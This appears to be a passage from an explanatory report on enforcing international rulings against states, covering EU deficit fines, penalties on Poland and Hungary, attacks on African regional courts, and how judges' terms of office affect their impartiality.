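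The Commission sued the Council. *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) rejected the complaint about the failed votes as inadmissible, because a proposal that fails to win a majority produces no decision that a court can annul. It did annul the ministers' own text, because they could not invent a different procedure even though they were free not to follow the Commission.

*Court Annuls EU Ministers' Deficit Decision* (Barthelemy, 2004) reported that the Commission's president thought the ruling confirmed the role of the budget rules, while Germany praised the rules' flexibility. Daniel Gros, who ran a think tank in Brussels, probably gave the most accurate reading when he told the American broadcaster VOA that on fines "it is the council that has the last word". The Court could annul a council decision, but it could not make the decision itself if the council failed to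 act. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules, and by 2007 both procedures had ended without a fine.

### Reversed voting and a fine of zero

After the euro-area debt crisis, the EU changed what happens if ministers cannot agree. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), the Commission recommends a fine, normally 0.2 per cent of GDP, when a country is found not to have taken effective action. The fine applies unless a qualified majority of euro-area ministers rejects it within ten days, a procedure known as reverse qualified majority voting. This resembles snapback, except that no single country can force the sanction through.

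The 2003 votes suggest that reversed voting might not have helped much. Germany's supporters needed 21 of the 60 votes to block a notice. With the same weights and reversed voting, they would have needed 40 to reject a fine. The four countries that opposed the ministers' text had only 20 votes between them, so the others had exactly 40. Some of these others might have been unwilling to cancel a fine openly, but reversed voting mainly stops a minority from shielding a country, and Germany had most of the votes on its side.

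The first serious test came in July 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. Fines of 0.2 per cent of GDP would have come to more than €2 billion for Spain and about €360 million for Portugal. The regulation let the Commission reduce or cancel a fine if the government made a reasoned request, and both governments did. The Commission recommended fines of zero, which took effect when the ministers let the deadline pass.

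Reversed voting had made it harder for ministers to stop a fine, but it also meant that ministers who wanted to fine Spain would have needed a qualified majority to change the Commission's recommendation. The power to shield a country had moved from the ministers to the Commission, which was under pressure from several governments. According to press reports, even Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, usually a strict defender of the rules, lobbied commissioners to spare Spain.

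There was a reasonable argument for leniency, since a fine takes money from a government that already has too little, and about a fifth of Spain's workforce was unemployed. But two months earlier, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had answered "because it is France" when asked why France kept getting more time.

Ministers have been willing to punish false statistics. According to Parltrack, the Commission investigates and proposes a fine, and the Council makes the final decision. In 2015, the Council fined Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its health spending. That breach was in the past, the facts were fairly clear, and the fine was too small to affect Spain's budget.

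### Large states since the 2024 reform

The EU rewrote its budget rules in April 2024. Each government now agrees a spending path with the Commission and the Council for four or five years, or up to seven if it promises reforms and investment. Compliance depends mainly on whether spending stays on that path. The reform also reduced the fines at the end of the procedure to at most 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, up to a total of 0.5 per cent. The hope was that ministers would find smaller fines easier to impose. An agreed path leaves less to argue about later, but a large country can bargain over the path itself. Ministers still decide on the Commission's recommendations.

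Large countries have sometimes faced the procedure. In July 2024, ministers opened cases against seven countries, including France and Italy, and later gave France until 2029 to correct its deficit. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* reports that in November 2026 the Commission put eight of the ten open cases on hold, including those against France, Italy and Poland. It asked ministers to find that the other two countries, Bulgaria and Hungary, had taken no effective action. Such a finding could lead the EU to suspend some of their funding, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary*.

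The Commission declined to open a case against Germany, although it accepted that the German deficit was above 3 per cent and that defence spending did not fully explain the excess. Its reasons, quoted in Imola Oggi's *Germania con deficit sopra il 3%, ma Bruxelles non apre procedura* (2026), were that the unexplained part was small and the forecasts were very uncertain. A year earlier, the Commission had examined Germany and Finland together and found a case justified only for Finland.

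This is weak evidence of favouritism, because Finland's deficit was considerably larger than Germany's, and in 2026 the Commission spared Lithuania along with Germany. An episode from 2012 looks more like favouritism. Ministers decided to suspend €495 million of Hungary's EU funds over its deficit in the same week that they relaxed Spain's target. They lifted the suspension before it took effect, after Hungary changed its budget.

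### How the Court fines a government

If the Commission thinks a government has broken EU law, it first tries to settle the matter by letter and can then sue under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Another member state can also sue, under Article 259. A government that loses must comply. If it does not, the Commission can return to the Court under Article 260 and ask for a fine, but the Court decides the amount. The Court can also impose daily penalties while a case is pending if the government disobeys an interim order.

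The Court therefore judges the breach and chooses the sanction, while the Commission brings the case and collects the fine. This combines judging and punishment more closely than a system in which a court's rulings go to a political body for enforcement. If a government refuses to pay, the Commission subtracts the debt from money it owes that government, a practice it calls offsetting and applies to all debtors.

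### Poland's daily penalties

In 2021, the Czech Republic sued Poland over Turów, an open-cast coal mine near their border. The Court's Vice-President ordered Poland to stop mining until the Court ruled. Poland kept mining, and on 20 September the Vice-President set a penalty of €500,000 a day. The two countries settled in February 2022 and ended the case.

Poland argued that the settlement had cancelled the penalty too. The Commission disagreed and deducted about €68.5 million for all 137 days. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s appeal* (2026) explains that judges can lift a penalty for the future, but neither they nor the parties can cancel what is already due.

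The case was settled before the Court ruled on whether the mine broke EU law, although one of its advisers had concluded that it did. Poland lost the money for disobeying an order. The Court describes such a penalty as preventive rather than punitive, but a government that would have won its case would still lose the money. Interim penalties stop a guilty state from gaining from delay, but they increase the risk of a wrongful sanction.

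The larger dispute concerned a disciplinary chamber of Poland's Supreme Court that could punish judges for their rulings. In July 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the chamber, and it later set a penalty of €1 million a day from 3 November. Poland objected that the EU treaties leave the organisation of courts to the member states, and its Constitutional Court agreed. The Court of Justice replied that member states must still respect EU law, including the independence of judges, when they organise their courts.

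In June 2022, Poland passed a law that brought it partly into compliance. The Court of Justice halved the penalty, but only from 21 April 2023, and the penalty ended that June, when the final judgment went against Poland. Poland then asked the Commission to return everything it had deducted for the period after the law took effect or, failing that, half of the deductions for the part of that period before the Court halved the penalty. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025) reports that the EU's lower court, the General Court, refused because the Commission had been "obliged" to collect the full amount and reducing it would have undermined the original order. The dispute concerned about €320.2 million, including interest.

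According to European Newsroom, the dispute ended only when Poland changed its government in 2023. Even Poland's partial concession in 2022 may have had little to do with the fine, because the Commission was also withholding about €35 billion in EU pandemic recovery money until Poland reformed its treatment of judges. Notes from Poland (2025) reported that the new government blamed its predecessor for the fine but still planned to appeal.

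### Hungary's asylum fine

In December 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Hungary was unlawfully denying people access to asylum, detaining them in zones at the border, and removing people without proper procedures. Hungary closed the zones but continued most of the other practices. On 13 June 2024, the Court ordered it to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for every further day of delay. The Court's *Asylum policy* (2024) describes the breach as "unprecedented" because Hungary was deliberately avoiding a whole common policy and pushing its share of the work onto other countries. The Court went far beyond the Commission's cautious request, setting the lump sum at more than 191 times the amount sought and the daily penalty at more than 61 times.

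After Viktor Orbán's government ignored two payment deadlines, the Commission began deducting the lump sum from Hungary's EU funds in September 2024 (Liboreiro 2024). In a 2025 reply to Szabó, *Regarding the Execution of the Judgment of the Court of Justice*, the Commission's budget department said that Hungary had paid nothing itself. The Commission had demanded seven months of daily penalties and had by then recovered the lump sum and three months of penalties, a total of €293 million plus interest. Collection was slow but did not depend on Hungary's cooperation. By April 2025, the deductions had reached €357 million, according to Hungarian media cited in Hungarian Conservative's *EU Commission’s Migration Fines on Hungary Exceed €500M*.

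| Case | Penalty | Period | Total due, without interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, Turów mine | €500,000 a day | 20 September 2021 to 3 February 2022 | €68.5 million |
| Poland, disciplinary chamber | €1 million a day, then €500,000 | 3 November 2021 to 4 June 2023 | €556.5 million |
| Hungary, asylum | €200 million, then €1 million a day | Since 13 June 2024 | About €1.1 billion by early December 2026 |

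Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán in the April 2026 election, wants to end the fine but keep a strict border policy. Portfolio's *Egyetlen húzással inthet búcsút a magyar kormány a milliárdos uniós büntetésnek* (2026) reports that a deal with the Commission is close and may depend on two temporary asylum laws that expire at the end of the year. In September, Magyar suggested a brief suspension, under which the fine would end if lawful rules applied for even one day, and slightly different rules could make the border just as strict the next day. Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) notes that experts doubt the Court would accept the lapse of the two laws as enough.

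The Commission insists on full compliance. But it also decides, at least at first, when to stop demanding payment, and it has reasons to help a friendlier government. If it accepted a token change, Hungary would have no reason to complain to the Court, and few others could.

### Why the court fines held better

Ministers must vote several times before they can fine a government for its deficit, and each vote is another chance to bargain, whereas nobody has to vote after a court judgment. The Commission cannot waive the debt, so threatening the Commission achieves little. When journalists asked in September 2026 how Hungary could escape the fine, a Commission spokesperson replied that Hungary and the Court would have to work that out, according to Világgazdaság's *Itt a válasz Brüsszelből* (2026).

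The Commission has been easier to influence when it could choose whether to withhold money. In December 2023, it released about €10 billion that it had withheld from Hungary over concerns about the independence of its courts, while Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was threatening to block EU decisions on Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions. The European Parliament suspected a political deal and sued the Commission.

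The judicial route has its own weak point at the start, because hardly any case reaches the Court unless the Commission brings it. The political scientists Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone found that the Commission has brought far fewer cases since 2004, and argue that its leaders held back to keep governments' support for its other plans. Verfassungsblog's *Rule of Law Chickens Coming Home to Roost* (2024) notes that proceedings over threats to the rule of law have been relatively rare. A dominant party that cannot influence the judges may still persuade the prosecutor not to bring a case.

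The fines also raised money much more effectively than they changed policy. Hungary's penalty is €365 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of its GDP, and Orbán put up with it for nearly two years. Larger sums had more effect. Mediafax's *Ungaria, aproape de deblocarea a 10 miliarde de euro din fondurile UE* reports that Hungary's parliament changed more than 100 laws in the summer of 2026 to release €16.4 billion in withheld EU funds. In the same months, parliament kept the asylum rules that were costing Hungary €1 million a day. But the new government also agreed with many of the reforms needed to release the funds, so the size of the sums explains only part of the difference.

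### Countries that pay in more than they receive

Poland and Hungary both receive more from the EU budget than they pay into it, so they are poor stand-ins for a dominant party, which would more likely be paying for everyone else.

The Commission can still use offsetting to collect fines from a country that pays in more than it gets back, because it deducts them from what it pays out, and even Germany and France each receive more than €10 billion a year. The Court has fined such net contributors too. In 2005, it ordered France to pay €20 million, plus almost €58 million for every six months of further delay, for failing to stop the sale of undersized fish. France paid the lump sum and one instalment, then complied, 15 years after the Court first ruled against it. Italy has paid several hundred million euros, much of it over illegal landfills and other waste. In March 2025, the Court fined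 Germany €34 million for adopting EU rules on whistleblowers late.

So large contributors do pay, but these fines were small for them and concerned matters on which they had little reason to defy the Court. No large contributor has refused to pay over an issue that mattered as much to it as asylum did to Orbán.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a refusal would be harder to handle. Suppose a large state pays 30 a year into the common budget and receives 14. The Commission can deduct at most 14 a year. If the state responds by withholding its contribution, the budget loses 30 and saves 14, so the other members are 16 worse off. A small state that pays in 2 and receives 6 would lose 4 a year in the same standoff. The Court could fine the large state again, but the Commission would have to deduct the new fine from the same 14. The large state would risk its place in the EU's single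 market, which is probably worth far more to it than its contribution. However, the other members cannot expel it, and a lasting breakdown would hurt them too.

A small state can also have leverage if the others need its vote. Magyar wants the EU to return the fines it has already collected, and Mediafax's *Premierul Ungariei cere UE să returneze amenzile pentru migrație și fondurile blocate* reports that he is confident of success because the next long-term EU budget needs unanimous approval. The Court's ruling on Turów makes it very unlikely that anyone can lawfully cancel the old penalties, but it would not prevent the member states from adding a similar sum to Hungary's share of the next budget.

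## Regional courts in Africa: what governments did after losing

The regional courts of southern, eastern and western Africa decide whether a member state broke the treaty, but the losing state must carry out the judgment. The European Commission can deduct an unpaid fine from money it owes a government, while these courts have no similar way to make a government comply. The member states also appoint the judges and can change the courts' powers, so a government that loses can ignore the judgment, attack the court, or both.

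Alter, Gathii and Helfer (2016), in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, compared how Zimbabwe, Kenya and The Gambia each attacked a regional court after losing a case there. They interviewed more than 50 officials, judges and lawyers. All three courts had been deciding cases for only a few years, allowed individuals to sue governments directly, and needed a consensus of the member states for any change to their powers. Yet Zimbabwe shut its court down, Kenya weakened its court, and The Gambia's attack failed completely.

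### Southern Africa: a tribunal without enough judges

In October 2007, Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, asked the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) to stop the government from taking his land. Another 77 white farmers joined the case. After the tribunal temporarily barred Zimbabwe from evicting him, supporters of President Robert Mugabe kidnapped and beat Campbell and his son-in-law and burned their farm.

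In *Campbell v. Zimbabwe* (2008), the SADC Tribunal held that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to the courts, discriminated against them by race and failed to compensate them fairly. The finding on discrimination was the most controversial. Zimbabwe argued that most large landowners were white because of colonial history, and one judge agreed that any land reform would mainly affect them. The majority answered that redistribution might have been lawful if the land had gone to the poor, but most of it had gone to members of the ruling party.

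Zimbabwe did not comply. The SADC Tribunal's *Campbell v Zimbabwe* (2009) cites a letter in which the deputy attorney-general wrote, three weeks after the judgment, that prosecutions of farmers should resume. In June 2009, the tribunal reported Zimbabwe to SADC's Summit of heads of state. The treaty lets the Summit punish persistent non-compliance, but the Summit had never used this power. It asked the region's justice ministers for legal advice instead. Zimbabwe's justice minister argued to them in a 42-page memorandum that the tribunal did not legally exist because too few states had ratified its protocol. An outside expert later rejected the argument, but it kept the ministers from discussing sanctions.

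In August 2010, the Summit ordered a review of the tribunal. It also failed to renew the terms of five judges or replace a Zimbabwean judge whom Mugabe had withdrawn. That left four judges, too few to accept new cases. Appointments needed every government's consent, and the protocol had no rule on whether judges could stay on until replaced. Zimbabwe could therefore stop the tribunal without winning a vote, as the United States later did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

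SADC's executive secretary insisted that nobody had suspended the tribunal. But in May 2011, the Summit's communiqué "reiterated" a moratorium on all the tribunal's cases. Several people told Alter and colleagues that SADC secretariat staff had helped Zimbabwe misrepresent the leaders' decisions in official statements. The leaders have not released the minutes, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

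The tribunal's defenders included the justice ministers, who recommended reappointing the judges and in 2012 proposed a compromise that would have preserved individuals' right to sue. Lawyers and human-rights groups also lobbied for the tribunal, but the secretariat kept them out of the meetings, and Mugabe could dismiss groups with foreign funding as agents of the West. He blocked each compromise while the remaining judges' contracts ran out. In August 2014, the leaders adopted a new protocol that lets only states bring cases. A former judge called the new court "toothless and useless", and governments so reluctant to confront Zimbabwe do seem unlikely to sue one another.

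National courts could have enforced the Campbell judgment, but Zimbabwe's High Court refused, according to ESCR-Net's *Mike Campbell and Others v. Republic of Zimbabwe*. In South Africa, Campbell's lawyers won a ruling that forced Zimbabwe to pay about $20,000 to avoid losing its property there.

On 11 December 2018, South Africa's Constitutional Court held that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully and irrationally in helping to suspend the tribunal and in signing the 2014 protocol. It ordered the president to withdraw the signature, as the Law Society of South Africa's *Law Society Welcomes Concourt Judgment Relating to the SADC Tribunal* (2018) reports. Lawyers for Human Rights (2018) explains that the leaders had bypassed the treaty's amendment procedure and that Zuma had no authority to suspend the tribunal. The ruling came eight years after the tribunal lost its judges, and it bound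 only South Africa. The tribunal was still closed in November 2025, according to Freeth's *SADC Tribunal Still Closed* (2025).

### East Africa: new rules in seventeen days

In 2006, the members of the East African Community were Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. Its treaty requires an election for each country's seats in the regional legislature, but Kenya divided its seats among its political parties instead. Opposition politicians, including Anyang Nyong'o, sued. On 27 November 2006, the East African Court of Justice temporarily barred the community's officials from recognising Kenya's nominees.

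Kenya first tried to have the court abolished, but Uganda and Tanzania refused. Kenya then pressed the two Kenyan judges to leave the case and threatened to accuse them publicly of corruption. The accusation against one of them failed because the government had earlier thanked him for his service and wished him a "prosperous time" at the regional court.

Kenya's third attempt, amending the treaty, worked. The three presidents endorsed the plan three days after the ruling. Kenya's attorney-general drafted the amendments and chaired the meeting that finalised them, and the presidents adopted them on 14 December, on the sidelines of an unrelated meeting. The amendments created an appeals division and gave individuals only two months to file a complaint. They also made it possible to suspend or remove a judge over alleged misconduct in the judge's home country. Many of the court's judges also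 sit on national courts, so a government that lost a case could make the allegation itself.

The treaty required consultation with civil society, but Alter and colleagues found no evidence that the community's secretariat had arranged any. The East African Law Society challenged the amendments before the regional court itself. In August 2008, the judges agreed that the governments had broken the treaty by excluding the public, but let the amendments stand, perhaps because they realised that the governments would not reverse them.

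Kenya nevertheless obeyed the original ruling and held a proper election in May 2007. The ruling probably worked because nobody in Kenya had to carry it out. The court had addressed it to the community's officials, so Kenya had no seats in the legislature until it complied. The legislature's new session also started more than six months late, which gave Uganda and Tanzania a reason to want the dispute settled. Uganda's president sent envoys to urge Kenya to hold the election.

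The court has since heard many human-rights cases, although the treaty postponed its power to hear them until the members agreed on a further protocol. The amendments still protect governments to some extent, because the appeals division applies the two-month limit strictly and has dismissed several credible complaints.

### West Africa: The Gambia's six amendments

In June 2008, the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) ordered The Gambia to release Ebrima Manneh, a journalist, and pay him $100,000. The government ignored both the proceedings and the judgment. A year later, the court refused to dismiss a case brought by Musa Saidykhan, another Gambian journalist, who had fled abroad with clear signs of torture.

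In September 2009, President Yahya Jammeh's government proposed six changes to the court's rules. The main ones would have required victims to go through their national courts first, limited the court to applying treaties that the accused state had ratified, and allowed the losing side to appeal. Other international courts have similar rules. But Jammeh controlled The Gambia's judges, and the country had not ratified the UN convention against torture, so the changes might well have ended Saidykhan's case.

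Officials at the ECOWAS Commission, the organisation's secretariat, told lawyers and human-rights groups in advance about the meeting that would consider the proposals. Eleven groups issued a joint protest. Femi Falana, who led the West African Bar Association, filed an emergency suit on behalf of two organisations, and the press covered the suit. Legal experts from the member states then advised against the changes, and the justice ministers followed that advice a week later. Accounts differ on whether the ministers were unanimous, voted 9 to 6, or saw The Gambia withdraw its proposal. The Gambia gave up on the amendments but ignored the court's 2010 award of $200,000 to Saidykhan.

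### Procedure or influence?

| Court | Losing government | Member states at the time | Time from ruling to decision on the court's future | Did the government obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern African tribunal | Zimbabwe | 15 | 45 months | No, apart from the payment in South Africa |
| East African court | Kenya | 3 | 17 days | Yes |
| West African court | The Gambia | 15 | 16 months | No |

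The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that some governments had more influence than others. The Gambia was small and had a bad reputation, Kenya had the largest economy in its region, and many African leaders admired Mugabe for ending white rule in Zimbabwe.

Alter and colleagues accept that The Gambia's weakness made it easier to refuse, but do not think this decided the outcome. The Gambia also asked for less than the other two governments did. Many of the court's pending cases were against Nigeria, the most powerful member, so other governments had reasons to want a weaker court too. Alter and colleagues argue that the outcome depended on whether the secretariat followed the rules on consultation, because doing so gave lawyers and human-rights groups time to organise. Of the three secretariats, only the Commission in West Africa followed them.

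However, a secretariat's behaviour may depend on who is attacking the court. The officials in East Africa were under intense pressure from Kenya, and those in southern Africa became more secretive as Mugabe pushed harder. The officials in West Africa faced only The Gambia, and they might have been less brave against Nigeria. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the secretariat's behaviour from that of the attacking government's influence. Influence is also hard to measure. Zimbabwe's economy was in ruins, so the country ranks above Kenya in influence only if Mugabe's prestige counts for a great deal.

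The voting rules explain part of the difference more directly. The Gambia needed the other members to agree to a change, whereas Zimbabwe only had to withhold its agreement to new judges. Alter and colleagues say appointment procedures cannot explain which attacks succeeded, but by their own account the empty seats left the other governments to choose between a weaker tribunal and none. The Gambia could not have used this method, because judges on the West African court stay in office until their successors arrive. Kenya needed the consent of two neighbours and got only the changes they would accept.

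The other southern African governments put up with Zimbabwe's obstruction, and the voting rules do not explain why. Sympathy over land was probably one reason, because many of them had inherited similar disputes from colonial rule. A former official of the region's lawyers' association summed up Zimbabwe's argument to the other governments as "if it happens to us, it happens to you next".

An attack on the ECOWAS Court by Nigeria would better test the two explanations. In October 2025, Nigeria's attorney-general complained that losing parties cannot appeal against the court's judgments, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. The Gambia's requests in 2009 included a right of appeal. The Gambia also wanted victims to go through national courts first, and applicants to the African Court, a continental human-rights court, alleged that West African chief justices had proposed the same rule. As of October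 2026, victims could still go directly to the ECOWAS Court.

ECOWAS combined the court's legal texts into a single act in December 2025. *Report on Study on the Supplementary Act* (Enabulele, Olorunfemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an act binds members without each state's separate consent. This rules out the argument Zimbabwe made about ratification, but it could also let governments weaken the court more quickly.

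### How many judgments governments carry out

The ECOWAS Court kept its powers, but governments have not carried out most of its judgments. The court sends a writ to the losing state, whose own authorities must execute it under national law. The court's figure for the share of judgments enforced was 22 per cent in June 2025 (The Guardian (Nigeria), *Concerns over 22% enforcement of ECOWAS Court judgments*). Its president, Ricardo Gonçalves, put the share at about 30 per cent that October (allAfrica, *Ecowas Court President Seeks Member States' Cooperation to Enforce Judgements*) and at 20 per cent in February 2026 (TheNigeriaLawyer). Such large changes in a few months are more likely to come from loose counting than from changes in governments' behaviour.

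The figures for individual countries are more precise. The Nigerian Bar Association's *ECOWAS Court President Ricardo Cláudio Monteiro Gonçalves Delivers Address at Bilateral Meeting* (2026) lists 128 cases against Nigeria: 66 are closed, 10 have been executed and 52 await execution. If the closed cases required nothing further, Nigeria has carried out 10 of 62 judgments, or 16 per cent. The Gambia has carried out two of eight, according to allAfrica's *Unified Justice, Distinct Paths*.

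Gonçalves told Nigerian officials that governments rarely refuse outright to carry out judgments. More often, he said, no office is responsible for doing so, or there is no money in the budget. He was a guest seeking their help, and in the same month he also blamed a lack of political will. ECOWAS has had rules since 2012 for punishing members that fail in their obligations, but he said its political bodies had not used them effectively. The court has resorted to publicity, and in September 2026 it trained journalists to press governments to comply (Olugbode, 2026, *ECOWAS Court Turns to Media as Enforcement Gap Threatens Impact*).

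Publicity sometimes helps. In 2019, the ECOWAS Court of Justice ordered Sierra Leone to let pregnant girls attend ordinary schools, and the government partly complied. In allAfrica's *Ecowas Court and Women's Rights in West Africa*, the legal scholar Maame Efua Addadzi-Koom credits the attention the case received and the fact that it sought a change of policy instead of compensation. She also says that eight of the 12 member states have not named an authority to execute judgments, but the court's *Compliance with the Court's decisions* says that 10 have. Nigeria has named one, so having an authority does not guarantee compliance.

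### When the heads of state punish

ECOWAS's leaders can act much faster when they want to. On 26 July 2023, soldiers overthrew Niger's president, Mohamed Bazoum. Four days later, the leaders closed their borders with Niger, suspended trade and financial transactions, and froze its assets in regional banks. They also threatened to use force if the soldiers did not restore Bazoum within a week. Nigeria, whose president chaired ECOWAS, cut off the electricity it supplied to Niger. The soldiers had announced the coup on television, so there was little to judge, and the leaders judged the breach and chose the sanction at a single meeting.

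According to the British International Studies Association (BISA), no other region has gone as far as Africa in outlawing coups or considering harsh sanctions against them. Self-interest is one likely reason, since any president could be overthrown. It may also make presidents reluctant to punish governments that ignore human-rights judgments, because their own government could be the next defendant. Consistent with this, ECOWAS members did not punish Jammeh for ignoring the judgments on the two journalists, but they sent troops to The Gambia in January 2017 when he refused to leave office after losing an election.

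In December 2023, the ECOWAS Court refused to hear the Niger military government's challenge to the sanctions because that government had taken power unconstitutionally. A week later, the court ordered Bazoum's release, and the military government ignored the order. The first decision protected the sanctions from a government that should not have benefited from its own coup. But ordinary people in Niger, who faced shortages of food and medicine, also lost a chance to have a judge consider whether the sanctions were proportionate.

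On 28 January 2024, Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso, all under military rule, announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. Less than four weeks later, ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, although Bazoum was still a prisoner. It cited humanitarian reasons, but it was also trying to persuade the three countries to stay. They left anyway on 29 January 2025, after the one-year notice period the treaty requires. None of them could have threatened the organisation's survival alone, but together they made up a fifth of its members.

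Their departure also hurt people who had nothing to do with the coups. In 2008, the ECOWAS Court held Niger responsible for failing to protect Hadijatou Mani, a woman sold into slavery as a girl. Someone in her position today could no longer sue Niger in that court.

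## What keeps judges impartial: appointment, tenure and money

Zimbabwe disabled the southern African tribunal by letting judges' terms run out. A government with that power may never need to use it if judges who want another term rule in its favour. Researchers studying the votes of international judges find that judges tend to favour the governments that appointed them, probably in part because they hope for another term.

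### Votes at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides disputes between states. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its 15 judges for nine-year terms, and judges can be re-elected. A state with a case before the court but no judge of its own nationality can appoint a judge for that case.

In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) analysed votes from the dozens of cases the court had decided since 1946. Judges voted for their own state about 90 per cent of the time. The average across both sides of a dispute is 50 per cent, because a vote for one side is a vote against the other. Posner and de Figueiredo also found strong evidence that judges favour states about as wealthy as their own.

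A judge's vote for their own country rarely decides a case, because each side usually has a judge and the two votes cancel out. In 1986, the American judge at the International Court of Justice sided with the United States, but the court held by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

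Sympathy for similar states matters more, because it can sway judges from countries not involved in the case. Ma and Guo's *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* found that between 2005 and 2016 judges favoured their home states and states that shared their language. Dyevre's *Decision Making on the World Court* (2025) used the court's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place the judges on a scale, and compared it with a similar scale for governments in the UN General Assembly. The judges divided along much the same lines as their home states. A dominant party with many allies could therefore gain more from the make-up of the whole bench than from its own judge.

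None of these studies can fully explain why judges vote this way. A government may choose a judge who already shares its views, or a judge may vote to please the government that controls the next appointment. A ban on second terms would remove only the second cause.

### The end of second terms in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is a better test, because it changed its judges' terms. Each member state of the Council of Europe has one judge on the court, who automatically sits on the main panels in cases against that state.

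In 2008, when judges still served renewable six-year terms, the political scientist Erik Voeten published a study of the court's dissents. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments, but no systematic favouritism towards geopolitical allies or culturally similar countries. Judges differed mainly in how far they thought the court should defer to governments in general. Judges from formerly communist countries were more likely to find against their own governments.

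On 1 June 2010, a new protocol replaced renewable terms at the European Court of Human Rights with a single nine-year term, including for sitting judges. In *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, Stiansen found that sitting judges sided less often with their own state once they could not be reappointed. The comparison covers the same judges under both rules, which largely rules out differences in who was appointed as an explanation.

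Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, examined the arguments in the separate opinions that judges can add to a ruling. Once judges could no longer serve a second term, they wrote more of these opinions, and more of them criticised the judge's own state while fewer defended it. *Gender and judging revisited* finds that female judges had favoured the state that appointed them more than male judges did, but only while a second term was possible. This also suggests that career pressure influenced judges.

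The same protocol let single judges and small committees deal with more cases, so the cases that reached the main panels may have changed too. A single term also leaves judges looking for another job afterwards, and Stiansen points out that governments can reward loyal judges with other posts.

A biased vote matters more on a small panel. On a panel of seven, the national judge decides the case only if the other six split evenly. If each of the six independently finds a violation with probability 0.8, that happens in about 8 per cent of cases. On a panel of three, at the same probability, the other two would disagree in 32 per cent of cases. Real judges influence one another, so these figures are a rough guide, but a small panel needs stricter rules on who may sit.

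### The judicial trilemma

Dunoff and Pollack (2017), in *The Judicial Trilemma*, drew on interviews with current and former judges at four international courts. They argue that a court can have high levels of at most two of three qualities:

- **Independence:** judges can decide without fear of punishment.
- **Accountability:** governments can hold judges responsible, mainly by refusing them another term.
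- **Transparency:** outsiders can see how each judge voted.

If a government can see how a judge voted and can refuse the judge another term, it can punish the judge for the vote. Protecting judges from this requires ending reappointment or keeping their votes secret. The table applies this reasoning to the four courts.

| Court | Can judges serve again? | Can outsiders see individual votes? | Quality in short supply |
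|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Yes, after nine years | Yes | Independence |
| European Court of Human Rights since 2010 | No | Yes | Accountability |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Yes, after six years | No | Transparency |
| WTO Appellate Body | Once, after four years | No | Transparency |

The trilemma is partly true by definition, since a judge whom governments can punish for a known vote is not independent. The evidence from studies of the EU's Court of Justice is mixed on whether hiding votes protects judges in practice.

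That court issues a single unsigned judgment, and its judges do not hear cases that the Commission brings against their own state. But governments can submit written observations in cases they are not party to. *Are Judges on Per Curiam Courts Ideological?* (Cheruvu, 2024) examines these observations in 3,719 judgments from 1960 to 1994, covering 5,434 separate legal issues. It focuses on the rapporteur, the judge who studies the file and drafts the judgment.

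When the home government of the judge drafting the ruling (the rapporteur) supported the party bringing the case, the court was 20.5 percentage points more likely to rule for that party. After allowing for other influences, including other governments' observations and differences between individual rapporteurs, the gap was 7.4 points. Support from any other government raised the likelihood by about 2.7 points. A government therefore had nearly three times as much influence when its own judge wrote the draft, even though that judge had only one vote.

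Cheruvu then checked what happened after a different party took power in the rapporteur's country. Judges who were trying to keep their jobs should have started to favour the new government, but he found no sign that they did. He concludes that judges agreed with their governments because they held the same views, and that unsigned rulings protected the judges from retaliation. He had fewer cases to study after a change of government, so he could have missed a small effect.

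*Shaping the Bench*, which covers every potential reappointment to the EU's court in Luxembourg, finds that governments replace judges for ideological reasons even though the judges vote in secret. Secrecy may protect a judge from punishment for one ruling without hiding the judge's general outlook. But governments reappoint most judges, partly because they want people who can influence the court's decisions. The study therefore disputes the common belief that renewable terms weaken independence. Its conclusion fits poorly with the evidence from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. One possible reason for the difference is that judges in Luxembourg never have to vote openly against the government that controls their reappointment.

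Secrecy also protects judges poorly when only a few hear each case. WTO appeal reports list the three judges but do not identify who wrote each opinion. In 2016 the United States still refused one judge a second term, citing particular appeals that judge had heard.

Formal rules can matter less than the governments that operate under them. *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* describes one contributor's examples from Latin America. In Colombia and Venezuela, rules meant to protect judges could fail when governments or criminals were determined to pressure them. In Costa Rica and Argentina, judges achieved some independence even though the rules gave politicians considerable control.

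### Are dependent tribunals more effective?

In 2005, the American law professors Eric Posner and John Yoo argued that independence can make an international tribunal less effective. In their view, states use tribunals mainly to get a neutral opinion on disputed facts or unclear rules. An arbitrator chosen by both sides, who hopes for more work from both, has good reason to find a solution each can accept. A judge with a secure post can pursue personal ideals or the interests of other states, and governments may then ignore the rulings or stop using the tribunal.

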